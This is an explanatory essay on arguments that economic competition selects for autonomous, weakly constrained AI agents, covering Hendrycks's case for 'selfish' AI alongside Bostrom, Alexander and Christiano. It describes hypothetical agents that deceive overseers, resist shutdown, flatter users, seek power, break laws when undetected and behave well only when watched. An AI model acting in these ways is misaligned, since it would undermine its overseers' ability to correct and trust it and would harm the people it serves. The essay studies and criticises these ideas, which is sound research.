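# Natural-selection arguments that economic competition favors autonomous AI agents over humans

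## The argument and the terms it uses

Natural-selection arguments about artificial intelligence hold that competition among firms and states will spread AI systems that act with little human supervision, even if nobody wants that outcome. They borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, that when some variants multiply faster than others, they become common without anyone planning it. In this general sense, natural selection can act on business practices and software as well as on animals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known modern version of the argument. Critics have replied that people breed AI systems, much as they breed dogs, and so choose the traits that spread.

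Two invented firms, Ashby and Brook, build and maintain online shops for retailers, using the same AI agents to write the code. At Ashby, an employee approves every action before the agent carries it out, including single edits and commands. Brook lets its agents work overnight and looks at the results in the morning. Suppose each firm looks after 100 shops in January, and by December Brook, being faster and cheaper, has 150 while Ashby still has 100. The share of shops running on code that nobody approved step by step has risen from 50% to 60%, though neither firm has changed its policy. Ashby's managers dislike the trend. Brook's managers may dislike it too, and would hire reviewers if every rival did the same. Ashby's owners then ask why growth has stopped, and Ashby drops approval for routine changes, so the practice has now spread by imitation as well as through Brook's growth.

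A choice similar to Ashby's has already come up with Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask users to approve each action. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans so that an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: users were approving 97% of the requests anyway, and business customers using the new mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). Some of that difference may reflect which customers chose to switch.

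A study of 1,053 paid testers complicates the story of Ashby and Brook. A research vendor swapped one routine request for a plainly dangerous command, which the testers stopped 13.6% of the time. The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already clicked through 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had less to lose than Ashby's employees would. Even so, a person's approval clearly doesn't guarantee a safe outcome, and a firm may be able to drop human approval without becoming less safe.

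For that reason, it helps to distinguish an agent's autonomy from its constraints, which everyday talk about "letting AI loose" conflates. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines. Its *autonomy* is the share of its decisions it makes without a person approving them first. A *constraint* is a limit on how it may pursue the task, such as "do not break the law". Brook's agents have more autonomy than Ashby's, but whether they have fewer constraints depends on what Brook allows them to do. A firm can give its agents high autonomy and still constrain them tightly.

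Autonomy in this sense also leaves out supervision while the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let it run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had largely switched from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent work and stepping in.

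### Spread without a planner

One way to explain why a practice spread is to find who wanted it and what they did about it. This works for Anthropic's change of default, which the company tested, decided on and announced. But motives can't explain the 60% market-wide share in the story of Ashby and Brook, because nobody intended it. A manager wants to meet a deadline, and a retailer wants a cheaper shop. The share is explained by selection, because the firms' practices differed and persisted, and one of them went with faster growth.

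Persuading or replacing the people responsible should help if a bad result comes from their bad intentions. But if it comes from selection, more careful managers at Brook will slow the company down and leave an opening for another firm.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what an explanation by selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, which in plain words are these:

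- *Variation*: the things in question differ from one another.
- *Retention*: later versions resemble the versions they came from. Lewontin, writing about biology, spoke of heritability.
- *Differences in fitness*: some variants multiply faster than others.

*Fitness* here means how quickly something grows or is copied or adopted relative to its rivals, regardless of its merit. A shoddy product that people adopt quickly is fitter than a good one they adopt slowly.

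Lewontin stressed how general the conditions are. Inheritance can work by any mechanism, including culture, so a working habit that one year's staff teach the next year's counts. The things that vary may be molecules, organisms or whole populations. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. Similarly, Brook can outgrow Ashby in a booming market without taking any of its customers. From the conditions alone, one can infer that the mix will change, but not how fast or in which direction.

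*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which all three conditions hold and no participant can aim at the result. Twenty AI agents, all running the same language model, answered sums with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their standing instructions. An agent earned 100 units for every answer and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The researchers then replaced it with a new agent, whose instructions they copied from one of the five most profitable survivors and reworded. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The agents never learned these rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

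Over ten runs of each version, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. The second market's payment rule did not depend on accuracy, but agents that wrote less paid less and also tended to get the sum wrong, presumably because they skipped the working. The researchers also ran a third version, in which they removed agents at random, to test whether the rewording alone could have caused the drop. In that version accuracy, if anything, drifted up, to 67%.

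The experiment is worth little as a forecast, because the experimenters imposed bankruptcy and copying by rule and real buyers of arithmetic do care whether the answers are right. But it demonstrates the mechanism well. A trait that nobody wanted or paid for took over because it came with another trait that saved money.

### The five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument comes down to five premises.

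1. Firms and states differ in how much they hand to AI and in how tightly they constrain it.
2. Firms and states keep and copy what succeeds.
3. More autonomy and fewer constraints bring success.
4. This pressure outweighs people's intentions, customers' wishes and the law.
5. What spreads costs people their livelihood or their control.

Premise 1, the variation condition, is the easiest to accept. Anthropic's February figures show that even among users of a single product, the rate of full auto-approval doubles with experience. Premise 2, retention, covers both ways a practice can persist in the story of Ashby and Brook, where the successful firm grows with its habits intact and the unsuccessful one imitates it. This premise could fail if firms misread why a rival did well, or if practices changed so fast that last year's success was no guide to this year.

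Premise 3 gives selection a direction, which Lewontin's conditions do not. It also contains two claims, that autonomy is an advantage and that loose constraints are, and the first may be true even if the second is false. If one of Brook's agents wipes a retailer's order history, Brook loses a client, and that loss affects Brook's fitness, just as the hours it saved on review do.

Premise 4 is about the relative size of competing incentives. If a retailer's contract requires a person to sign off on any change to the payment page, Brook still has a reason to skip the signature, but keeps it because losing the contract would cost more. Premise 5 is about who bears the consequences. It needs its own support because a practice can take over a market and harm hardly anyone. For example, spreadsheets replaced paper ledgers by much the same process, and few people regret the change.

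Premises 1 to 3 together give the *weak conclusion* that there is some pressure toward more autonomous and less constrained AI. Adding premise 4 gives the *strong conclusion* that this pressure decides the outcome. Premise 5 is the reason to worry about either. A measured advantage for firms like Brook would be substantial evidence for the weak conclusion. The strong one requires evidence that the advantage exceeds all opposing pressures and continues to do so as customers and legislators react. Writers do not always distinguish the two conclusions. Hendrycks writes cautiously that natural selection "may be a dominant force", but in a scenario he labels speculative, he makes the bolder claim that selection mostly determines what future AI systems are like.

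Even the weak conclusion depends on facts about markets and technology, because selection can also favor AI systems that spend resources on helping people. It sometimes does so in a mathematical model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). Copies of one system share the same weaknesses and can all fail at once. If people then restore first the systems that have served them well, helpfulness works as insurance. The effect disappears in the model when people cannot tell helpful systems from the rest, or when the systems no longer need people to restore them. So premise 3 does not follow from the logic of selection, and anyone who relies on it has to check it case by case.

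### The difference from power-seeking

The selection argument is easily confused with another argument, usually called instrumental convergence, that also ends with AI systems holding power over people. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, since both help with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, rightly treat this reasoning as separate from the selection argument.

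Omohundro's argument concerns how a single system would reason from its goals to its actions, so it applies in full to a world with one advanced AI and no rivals. Selection cannot operate in that world because there are no competing systems. Among thousands of simple agents that cannot plan, Omohundro's argument does not apply, but selection can still change which kinds are common. This happened among the agents of Pilgrim and colleagues, which did not know about the payment rule and so could not have planned around it.

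The two problems therefore call for different remedies. A developer who gave an AI exactly the right goals would solve Omohundro's problem for that AI, but the selection argument would remain, since a competitor could still deploy a less scrupulous AI and grow faster. A binding agreement among all developers might remove the competition without solving Omohundro's problem. The two processes could also reinforce each other. If systems that gather resources and resist shutdown do better in the market, competition among developers would spread the tendencies Omohundro described. Lo and Zhao read Hendrycks's contribution this way.

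### Early versions

The selection argument is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler sent a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he proposed that usefulness to people plays the same role among machines as natural selection does among plants and animals, and he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter contains little about competition between people, which Butler added in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. A treatise inside the novel argues that machines cannot struggle for existence themselves, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects to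 improve his machines "is left behind in the race of competition". Taylor and Dorin trace the idea through other Victorian writers in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, imagined a machine that made slightly varying copies of itself, of which those best at getting fuel would tend to last longest. Marshall's machines evolve without people choosing among them, but most modern versions of the argument start from Butler's situation, in which people choose machines under pressure from one another.

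Versions of premises 3 and 4 appear in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He also argued that built-in rules of conduct strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and that human competition would then favor the more dangerous ones. He offered no data for either judgment. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues still described warnings about the evolution of AI as "largely made in the abstract".

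## Hendrycks's case that selection will favor selfish AI agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* for a general audience in early 2023. ChatGPT was a few months old, and AI agents that could work unattended for hours hardly existed. The paper is therefore a forecast, and later sections test it against newer evidence.

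Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He concludes from these two claims that the most influential AI agents will likely be selfish.

The claim about dominance is premise 4 of the five. "Selfish" combines premises 3 and 5, since selfish behavior both spreads a system and harms somebody else. In the slides for his course on machine-learning safety, Hendrycks replaces the paper's cautious "may" with "will", writing that natural selection "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs". The difference matters because a reader who gives selection a 40% chance of dominating, and selfish agents an 80% chance if it does, arrives at 32% by this route, which is worrying but well short of "likely".

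### How AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects many varied AI agents, rather than a single all-powerful AI that escapes from a laboratory, because armies, companies and private users want different things. He adds that several different models together usually give better answers than one alone, and that a varied population survives shocks that would wipe out a uniform one, which is why farmers plant more than one kind of seed. These are good reasons to expect agents with different skills, but his argument depends on agents differing in how tightly people constrain them. He expects this difference because he thinks less responsible companies are likely to set weaker limits.

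He thinks AI agents meet the retention condition easily, because retention does not require reproduction. Developers copy a model outright or modify an earlier version. Agents can imitate other agents. Even a model that developers train from scratch inherits the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. His example from outside AI is the web browser. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and turned to Edge, which it builds on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through its fiercest rival. (Explorer lost its users partly because it had a name for being insecure. In this case, at least, selection favored the safer product.)

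Hendrycks bases the general point on the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Selection can affect that average as long as successors resemble their predecessors to some degree, though a slight resemblance isn't enough for a large effect. The equation also has a term for changes that arise during copying. If developers retrain each new version to remove a trait, that term can cancel whatever selection added.

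The last condition, differences in fitness, holds because people will buy, copy and imitate some AIs more than others. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if it varies, if the variation carries over, and if those with the trait tend to leave more information behind, *partly because the trait itself helps*. This causal requirement matters for his evidence on safety.

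Many harmless things meet all three conditions. Hendrycks lists musical genres, legal systems and car designs alongside AI agents, and explains that most of them are no threat because, for example, a car design is not an agent and a political party cannot exist without people. The danger must therefore come from AI agents' ability to act on their own and possibly compete with people for the same roles. He writes that Lewontin's conditions turn AI risk into "a question of degree", but he does not estimate the degree. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that the paper had no formal model.

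### The less optimistic story

Hendrycks illustrates the process with two hypothetical stories. In the optimistic one, a single well-meaning laboratory works out how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival version. The researchers' intentions then shape nearly every AI in use. There is no competition and hardly any variation, so natural selection cannot operate.

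The less optimistic story involves many competing companies. Hendrycks (2023) tells it through one chief executive in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a short version of the argument for Time magazine. The executive has an AI assistant draft emails and suggest purchases. When it does well, she gives it her whole inbox and then access to the bank accounts. She checks its work carefully at first, but less as months pass without an error. Then she starts giving it open-ended tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign, instead of detailed instructions. Meanwhile, she sees that companies that restrict their AIs are falling behind, and in the end her own role is largely nominal.

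The story is plausible because dropping the checks seems reasonable at each point. The testers who caught fewer dangerous commands after approving dozens of harmless ones behaved much as the chief executive does. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. By a statistical rule of thumb, a thousand decisions without an error are consistent with an error rate of about three in a thousand. If the agent makes a thousand decisions a week after the checks are dropped, that could mean three errors a week with nobody looking. An agent that cuts corners only when unwatched would also have the same clean record as a reliable one.

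In Hendrycks's story, some companies tell their agents "never break the law", while others say only "don't get caught breaking the law" or accept the risk when the fine is smaller than the profit. He expects agents with the looser instruction to outcompete the others, because they can do everything a law-abiding agent can and can also break the law on the rare occasions when doing so is profitable. For example, an illegal shortcut that saves $1,000 and is discovered one time in twenty is profitable on average if discovery costs less than $20,000.

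This reasoning about choice is sound, since extra options never hurt someone who chooses well among them, but it makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent judges the odds of discovery correctly. An agent that underestimates them will do worse than one that never considers illegal options. The second is that other people treat the two agents alike. If retailers learn that Brook's agents follow the rule "don't get caught" and Ashby's follow "never", some will switch to Ashby for that reason alone, and the extra options will have cost Brook more than they earned.

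By the end of the story, AIs are developing their own successors. Human designers have less influence over each new generation, and the systems with the fewest limits improve fastest and drift furthest. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside retell the story as the "Autonomous Economy" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and add a feedback loop. As AIs take over decisions, business speeds up until people can no longer follow it, which gives companies another reason to hand decisions to AIs.

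### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps a thing spread its own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. His examples are male lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males because a lioness without cubs mates sooner, and cuckoos, which leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Neither animal acts out of malice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, biologists likewise use "altruism" without requiring an intention to help, and measure its costs and benefits in expected offspring.

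Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusual way when he applies it to AI. If an AI automates a task and leaves someone without a job, he writes, "this is selfish behavior without any intent". He also counts an AI as selfish if it is so charming that people would protest its removal, if it helps build a more capable successor that people understand less well, or if it sets up a company so complicated that only AIs can run it.

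It isn't clear that job automation is selfish by biologists' standard. The encyclopedia entry *Altruism, Biological* distinguishes selfish acts from mutualistic ones, which raise the fitness of both sides. An AI that drafts contracts gains copies because it saves law firms money, so its relation with the firms is mutualistic. A paralegal who loses her job to it loses income but no offspring. Hendrycks states in his appendix that he measures selfishness by the spread of information, not by well-being, and she has lost nothing on that measure. He could reply that AI and people are competing for roles in the economy, and that she has lost hers. That would justify calling the AI selfish, but it would also make the power loom and the spreadsheet selfish.

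Hendrycks's conclusion relies on a much stronger sense of "selfish" than his premise, which applies the word to anything that spreads to someone's detriment. In the conclusion, selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", and he describes agents that deceive their overseers and prevent anyone from switching them off. The word now means that an agent's aims leave people out. The evidence for selfishness in the broad sense is overwhelming, since most successful technologies qualify, but it doesn't support a prediction about what AIs will be motivated to do.

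Boudry and Friederich notice a similar slide between levels. They write that one could describe cocker spaniels' genes as cleverly manipulating breeders by producing floppy ears, but it would not follow that spaniels are selfish or that anything needs explaining. They suggest a stricter test, under which an AI with some understanding of its own situation is selfish if its unconditional goals include continuing to exist, and perhaps reproducing, regardless of what its designers want. Software that merely replaces paralegals would not count as selfish under this test.

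They also suspect that the argument is circular. Hendrycks expects clever agents to work out how people are selecting them and to hide their selfishness, but an agent has a reason to hide it only if it is already selfish. This is a fair objection to any account of how selfishness begins, but a weaker one to the claim that selfishness that arose by accident or through bad training could survive people's attempts to remove it.

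Despite the ambiguity, part of the argument still works if the broad sense is used throughout. It then concludes that AI will displace people from more and more roles, even if no AI wants anything. This is an economic argument, and whether the result is bad depends on premise 5. Predicting deceitful or power-hungry agents requires separate reasons to think that selection favors each of those traits.

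### The traits he expects to spread

Hendrycks expects four traits to recur among AIs, and he compares them to eyes and teeth, which evolved independently on many branches of life.

The most obvious trait that selection favors is *usefulness*, because people adopt products that help them. *Apparent usefulness* works just as well when people can't tell the difference. Developers train AIs by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, so when people are wrong, training rewards an AI that shares their mistake or flatters them. This is Hendrycks's most convincing example of a harmful trait, because it requires only that users and trainers are sometimes fooled, not that the AI has goals.

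For *self-preservation*, Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. He expects the second is more likely to still be in use in ten years. That is surely right, and it is also true of the old ledger software in many banks. Such systems last because they are hard to remove, which can be costly for the customer but need not involve any drive to survive. Hendrycks adds that an AI might argue that it is indispensable, which would be a different and more worrying trait.

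*Power-seeking* has the weakest support. Hendrycks reasons that an agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, so owners will keep and copy it. But the owner gains only as long as the agent spends those resources on the owner's business. He also concedes in an appendix that seeking power and preserving oneself can both lower fitness. An agent that hoards everything may lose to one that divides its resources among offspring or allies, and he notes that elephants evolve to be much smaller where they have no predators. If so, selection does not favor either trait in general, and whether it does in a given market is a factual question.

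### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Selection has also produced vampire bats that feed their hungry neighbors and worker bees that die for the hive. Hendrycks therefore considers whether each of the main mechanisms proposed to explain cooperation would protect people from advanced AI.

*Reciprocity* can be direct or indirect. In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects help in return. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns an individual a reputation that makes others willing to help it. In the simplest models of direct reciprocity, helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit of being helped. Hendrycks argues that the benefit will shrink. Once a person's help is worth less to an AI than it costs to earn, the ratio exceeds one, and no number of future meetings would make helping worthwhile. He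 thinks AIs would then have no more reason to cooperate with people than people have to cooperate with ravens. In his slides, he adds that AIs would give up trading with people as people had less to sell them.

One economic reply is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one still profits by concentrating on what it does best. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, so Hendrycks's worry remains in that form. His argument also depends on timing, as he acknowledges. As long as people decide which AIs to run and copy, they have a great deal to offer, as they do in Lo and Zhao's model.

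*Kin selection* explains sacrifices for relatives. A gene for helping can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the benefit is more than twice the loss. (Hendrycks's paper accidentally reverses this condition, but the slides state it correctly.) Hendrycks observes that people are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that cows have not benefited much from this. If kin selection worked among AIs, it would make them favor one another.

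*Group selection* is the idea that groups of cooperators outdo groups of egoists. Hendrycks answers that AIs would do better in groups without people unless people contribute something, and that loyalty within a group often goes with cruelty toward outsiders, as among chimpanzees. Today's competing groups are mostly companies in which people and AI work together, so his argument applies only after people have stopped contributing.

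Finally, AIs might reason their way to *morality*. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths would be good for people, and AIs that knew them would act on them. He doubts all three assumptions. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total happiness, might conclude that digital minds produce more happiness per unit of energy than people do. A Kantian AI might refuse to kill or deceive anyone and still take no interest in whether people's lives go well. Although these examples are sketches rather than predictions, he succeeds in showing that the three assumptions are uncertain, which is all his argument needs.

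Hendrycks makes a good case that AIs that don't need people would have no evolutionary reason to be kind to them. His argument is weaker for the period before that, when an AI's success still depends on people. He is more hopeful about the remedies he proposes, which are incentives, built-in consciences and institutions.

### People and AIs compared

Hendrycks expects AIs to become fitter than people, mostly because of their hardware and their ability to copy themselves. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons. At a million times human speed, a machine would do eleven days of human thinking every second. An AI could keep up millions of relationships, where a person manages 100 to 200. It can copy itself exactly, while people need nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of schooling to produce another adult. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a thought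 experiment about a new species of humans who think and act 30% faster every year, do not age, and can create adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. After ten years, they would be about fourteen times as fast as at the start.

The speed figures compare individual parts rather than whole minds. A brain has billions of neurons working at once, and a large language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. A bigger problem is that most of the list concerns ability, which is not the same as fitness, since bacteria spread very well without being intelligent. The comparison does support the claim that AI can take over a role quickly once it does it better and more cheaply, because supply is no obstacle. Whether people end up worse off depends on what they do and own afterward.

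In his appendix, Hendrycks sets his view beside a cluster of older beliefs about AI risk, in which faulty training produces a single dangerous system. The main contrasts are these:

| | Older accounts, as Hendrycks describes them | Evolutionary view |
|---|---|---|
| What advanced AI resembles | An optimizer | A form of life |
| Which AIs matter | One, in the leading laboratory | Many, acting in the world |
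| Intent | AIs intend to disempower people | Behavior can be selfish without intent |
| How the harm comes | Suddenly | By gradual erosion |
| What AIs converge on | Instrumental goals, such as power | Fitness |
| Misalignment | Any amount is fatal | Some is inevitable |
| What to do | Find one airtight technical solution | Combine social and technical measures |

The column of older accounts is a composite, and few people would accept every line of it. But the contrast matters for a standard example in the older literature, an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world to do so. Hendrycks points out that such an AI would probably lose to rivals without its obsession if many AIs were competing. He uses the term *fitness convergence* for the possibility that AIs able to edit their own values would come under pressure to drop everything that does not help them spread, until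 they valued only spreading. Selection has so far worked without this, since animals care about food and mates and have no concept of fitness.

### Has competition already eroded safety?

Most of the paper is about the future, but Hendrycks also claims that the process has begun, citing the history of AI methods as evidence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining over 200 million moves a second under explicit rules that engineers could read. From the 2010s the leading systems used deep learning, in which a program adjusts a large network of numbers until the network performs well, without anyone writing down the rules. AlphaZero taught itself chess this way and could learn other games too. Large language models then gained skills that their developers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build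 a bomb. In his account, developers gave up transparency and control at each step to get better performance, and researchers who once spoke of "designing" AIs now speak of "steering" them.

The trend toward opacity is real, but under Godfrey-Smith's causal clause, competition does not seem to have selected for it. Philosophers of biology often use the example of the heart, which makes a thumping noise as it pumps blood. Hearts that thump became common only because they pump. Opacity seems to be a similar side effect. Customers wanted programs that could translate or write code, and deep learning supplied them. Nobody paid extra for not understanding how the programs worked, and an equally capable program with readable rules would probably have sold better, especially to banks and hospitals. Even a laboratory with no competitors would have had good reason to switch to deep learning.

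By-products can still do harm, as the wrong sums did in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. But if opacity is a by-product, a cheap way of reading a network's inner workings would remove the problem, and competition might even spread its use. If opacity itself gave AIs an advantage, for example by hiding conduct that owners profit from and regulators would punish, companies would resist such tools. The history of chess programs and chatbots fits the first explanation and offers no evidence for the second.

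It is also hard to say how much safety transparency provided. Deep Blue was harmless largely because it could only play chess, so comparing it with ChatGPT confuses a change in transparency with an enormous change in ability. Boudry and Friederich add that people can select well without understanding what they select. Breeders shaped crops and animals for centuries without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance, although they did produce some poisonous potatoes. The comparison is reassuring only for visible traits. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but an AI that behaves well under testing and badly afterward would pass the tests, and in that case opacity would matter a great deal.

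Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ford and Boeing as examples of how competition affects companies. Ford, under pressure from imports, developed its Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to match Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can lead a company to neglect safety, but not how often it does, because the authors chose them for their disasters and did not count the rivals who took more care.

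Hendrycks also argues that people have only "nominal influence" over which AI systems win. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise money against richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later also came to see selling products as necessary. From this Hendrycks concludes that the values of the companies' employees "do not stand a chance" against evolutionary pressures. Two companies are a small sample for so strong a claim, and both went on doing safety research. The episode does illustrate premise 2, since each company adopted a practice that was working for others. But that practice was a way of financing a company, and it would take a further argument to show that selection also shapes the traits of the AI systems such companies build.

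## Whether selection acts on AI systems, firms or economies

Suppose two firms, Brook and Ashby, use the same AI agents. If Brook outgrows Ashby, selection acts only on the firms and their habits. Selection would change the AI systems only if they competed too.

The *unit of selection* is the kind of thing whose differing success drives the process, but what gets copied can be something else. A fast cheetah catches more gazelles, but her cubs inherit her genes, not her body. Brook competes with Ashby for retailers, and a practice passes from one to the other. Lewontin's conditions have to hold for whichever unit an argument uses. Selection among firms needs lasting differences between firms. If every firm copies the best practice within a month, firms hardly differ and few fail, though practices still compete for adoption.

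Selection can also favor opposite traits at different levels. A cancer cell outnumbers its neighbors by dividing without restraint and may kill the body, but animals whose bodies suppress tumors leave more offspring. Similarly, an AI agent that flatters managers might spread from team to team inside a firm while costing the firm money. Competition among agents would then favor a trait that competition among firms selects against.

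In Hendrycks's argument, the competitors are mostly AI agents. Other writers give similar-sounding warnings about competition among minds, firms or whole countries.

### Minds that drop whatever doesn't pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines technology that can scan a human mind and run it on a computer. Such a mind, called an *upload*, can copy itself and buy skills from specialists. One upload stops doing arithmetic and rents an arithmetic module. Another lets an executive module manage its money and private life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and the outsourcers gradually outcompete them. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that the surviving assemblies of modules would be conscious, so they might run a rich and highly intelligent civilization that contains no conscious beings.

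In Bostrom's other scenario, the winners remain conscious but only work, because joking, dancing and friendship no longer help them compete. He calls the losers in both scenarios *eudaemonic agents*, which are conscious and still do things for their own sake.

Bostrom argues that people can afford such things today partly because evolution has not yet adapted them to modern life. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow. A population of uploads might double in days, far faster than any economy grows, and average income would then fall toward subsistence. Bostrom doubts that art and humor would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, since uploads need not attract mates and a trustworthy auditor could certify their abilities more efficiently than such displays could.

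In these scenarios, individual minds compete and are literally copied. Bostrom expects that some people would want to multiply, but the modules they rent need no goals of their own. But his argument works only if the activities that people value cost more than they earn. He says there is no strong reason to believe or reject this, and that he aims only to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

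He also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. If they start with half of all wealth and grow it by 2% a year while their rivals' half grows by 4%, after a century they are about seven times as rich as before but own an eighth of the total. Bostrom counts even this as a disaster, because the rivals take up space and materials that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Readers who care more about how people live than about unclaimed resources may find it tolerable if the richer side respects the poorer side's property, though Bostrom questions whether it would.

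Bostrom argues that a country could change which minds do well inside its borders by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. But unless the policy also makes the country more productive, less scrupulous countries will outgrow it, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". A country that foresees this may abandon the policy before it falls behind. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control evolution permanently. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a stable alliance or a shared moral code that enforces itself.

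The logic is right, but it doesn't establish how quickly selection acts. A policy that lowers annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point would leave a country only about 10% behind its rivals after a century, and other events during that time could outweigh the gap. Bostrom answers that long-run effects could arrive soon in a world of uploads, because populations there grow so quickly.

### Competitors that sacrifice what they value

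In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument to almost anything that competes. The title of his essay *Meditations on Moloch* refers to a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the god Moloch stands for everything inhuman in civilization. Alexander argues that a system can persist even when everyone in it hates it, and without anyone keeping it going, because each participant is only responding to the others. When competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who do so prosper, and the rest have to follow or disappear. Eventually they all lose the thing they valued and end up in the same positions relative to one another as before.

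Some of his fourteen examples are selection in Lewontin's sense. In one, rats on an island make art until food runs short. A sect of rats then gives up art to spend more time foraging, loses fewer members each generation, and takes over. But other examples involve no copying. The prisoner's dilemma can happen just once, with no one multiplying or dying out. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

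Bad incentives and selection often produce the same outcome, but incentives work through what people expect, while selection depends on what actually succeeds. Ashby's managers might drop approvals this week because they fear losing customers to Brook, even if those customers would have stayed. If careful firms do better, a market that weeds out bad decisions would eventually correct the managers' mistake. Evidence that executives feel pressure to automate therefore supports a claim about incentives more than one about selection.

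Alexander's essay treats AI mainly as a new opportunity to sacrifice something of value to compete. He describes a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that must treat its workers tolerably so they don't leave, and grow decent coffee so Americans will buy it. Competition serves people here because the plantation needs them. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the pressure to treat the pickers well disappears. This can happen even though the robot has no goals of its own and the owner may regret losing the workers.

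Alexander names four things that have kept competition from going to extremes: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and coordination through laws or customs. He expects technology to weaken most of them. His solution resembles Bostrom's singleton, a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

In its extreme form, the argument assumes competition so fierce that nobody can bear even a small extra cost, but most firms are not in that position. A firm with loyal customers or a patent can be quite generous and wasteful for years. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behavior, and that making it 95% selfish is almost enough for niceness to win. This objection works better against Alexander's examples about incentives than against his example of rats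 on an island. Two prisoners who care a little about each other may both keep quiet, but a slightly generous sect of rats still shrinks unless it gains at least as much from its generosity as it loses.

### Influence-seeking inside AI systems

Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend (*alignment*), places part of the competition inside the computer. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) first describes a slow failure that doesn't require ambitious AI. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can quickly learn which tactics reduce the number of reported crimes, but one of those tactics is discouraging victims from complaining. As AI makes trial and error more powerful, organizations get better at raising their scores, while people find it harder to notice that the scores no longer track what they care about. Strategies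 compete in this process, and organizations keep the ones that score best.

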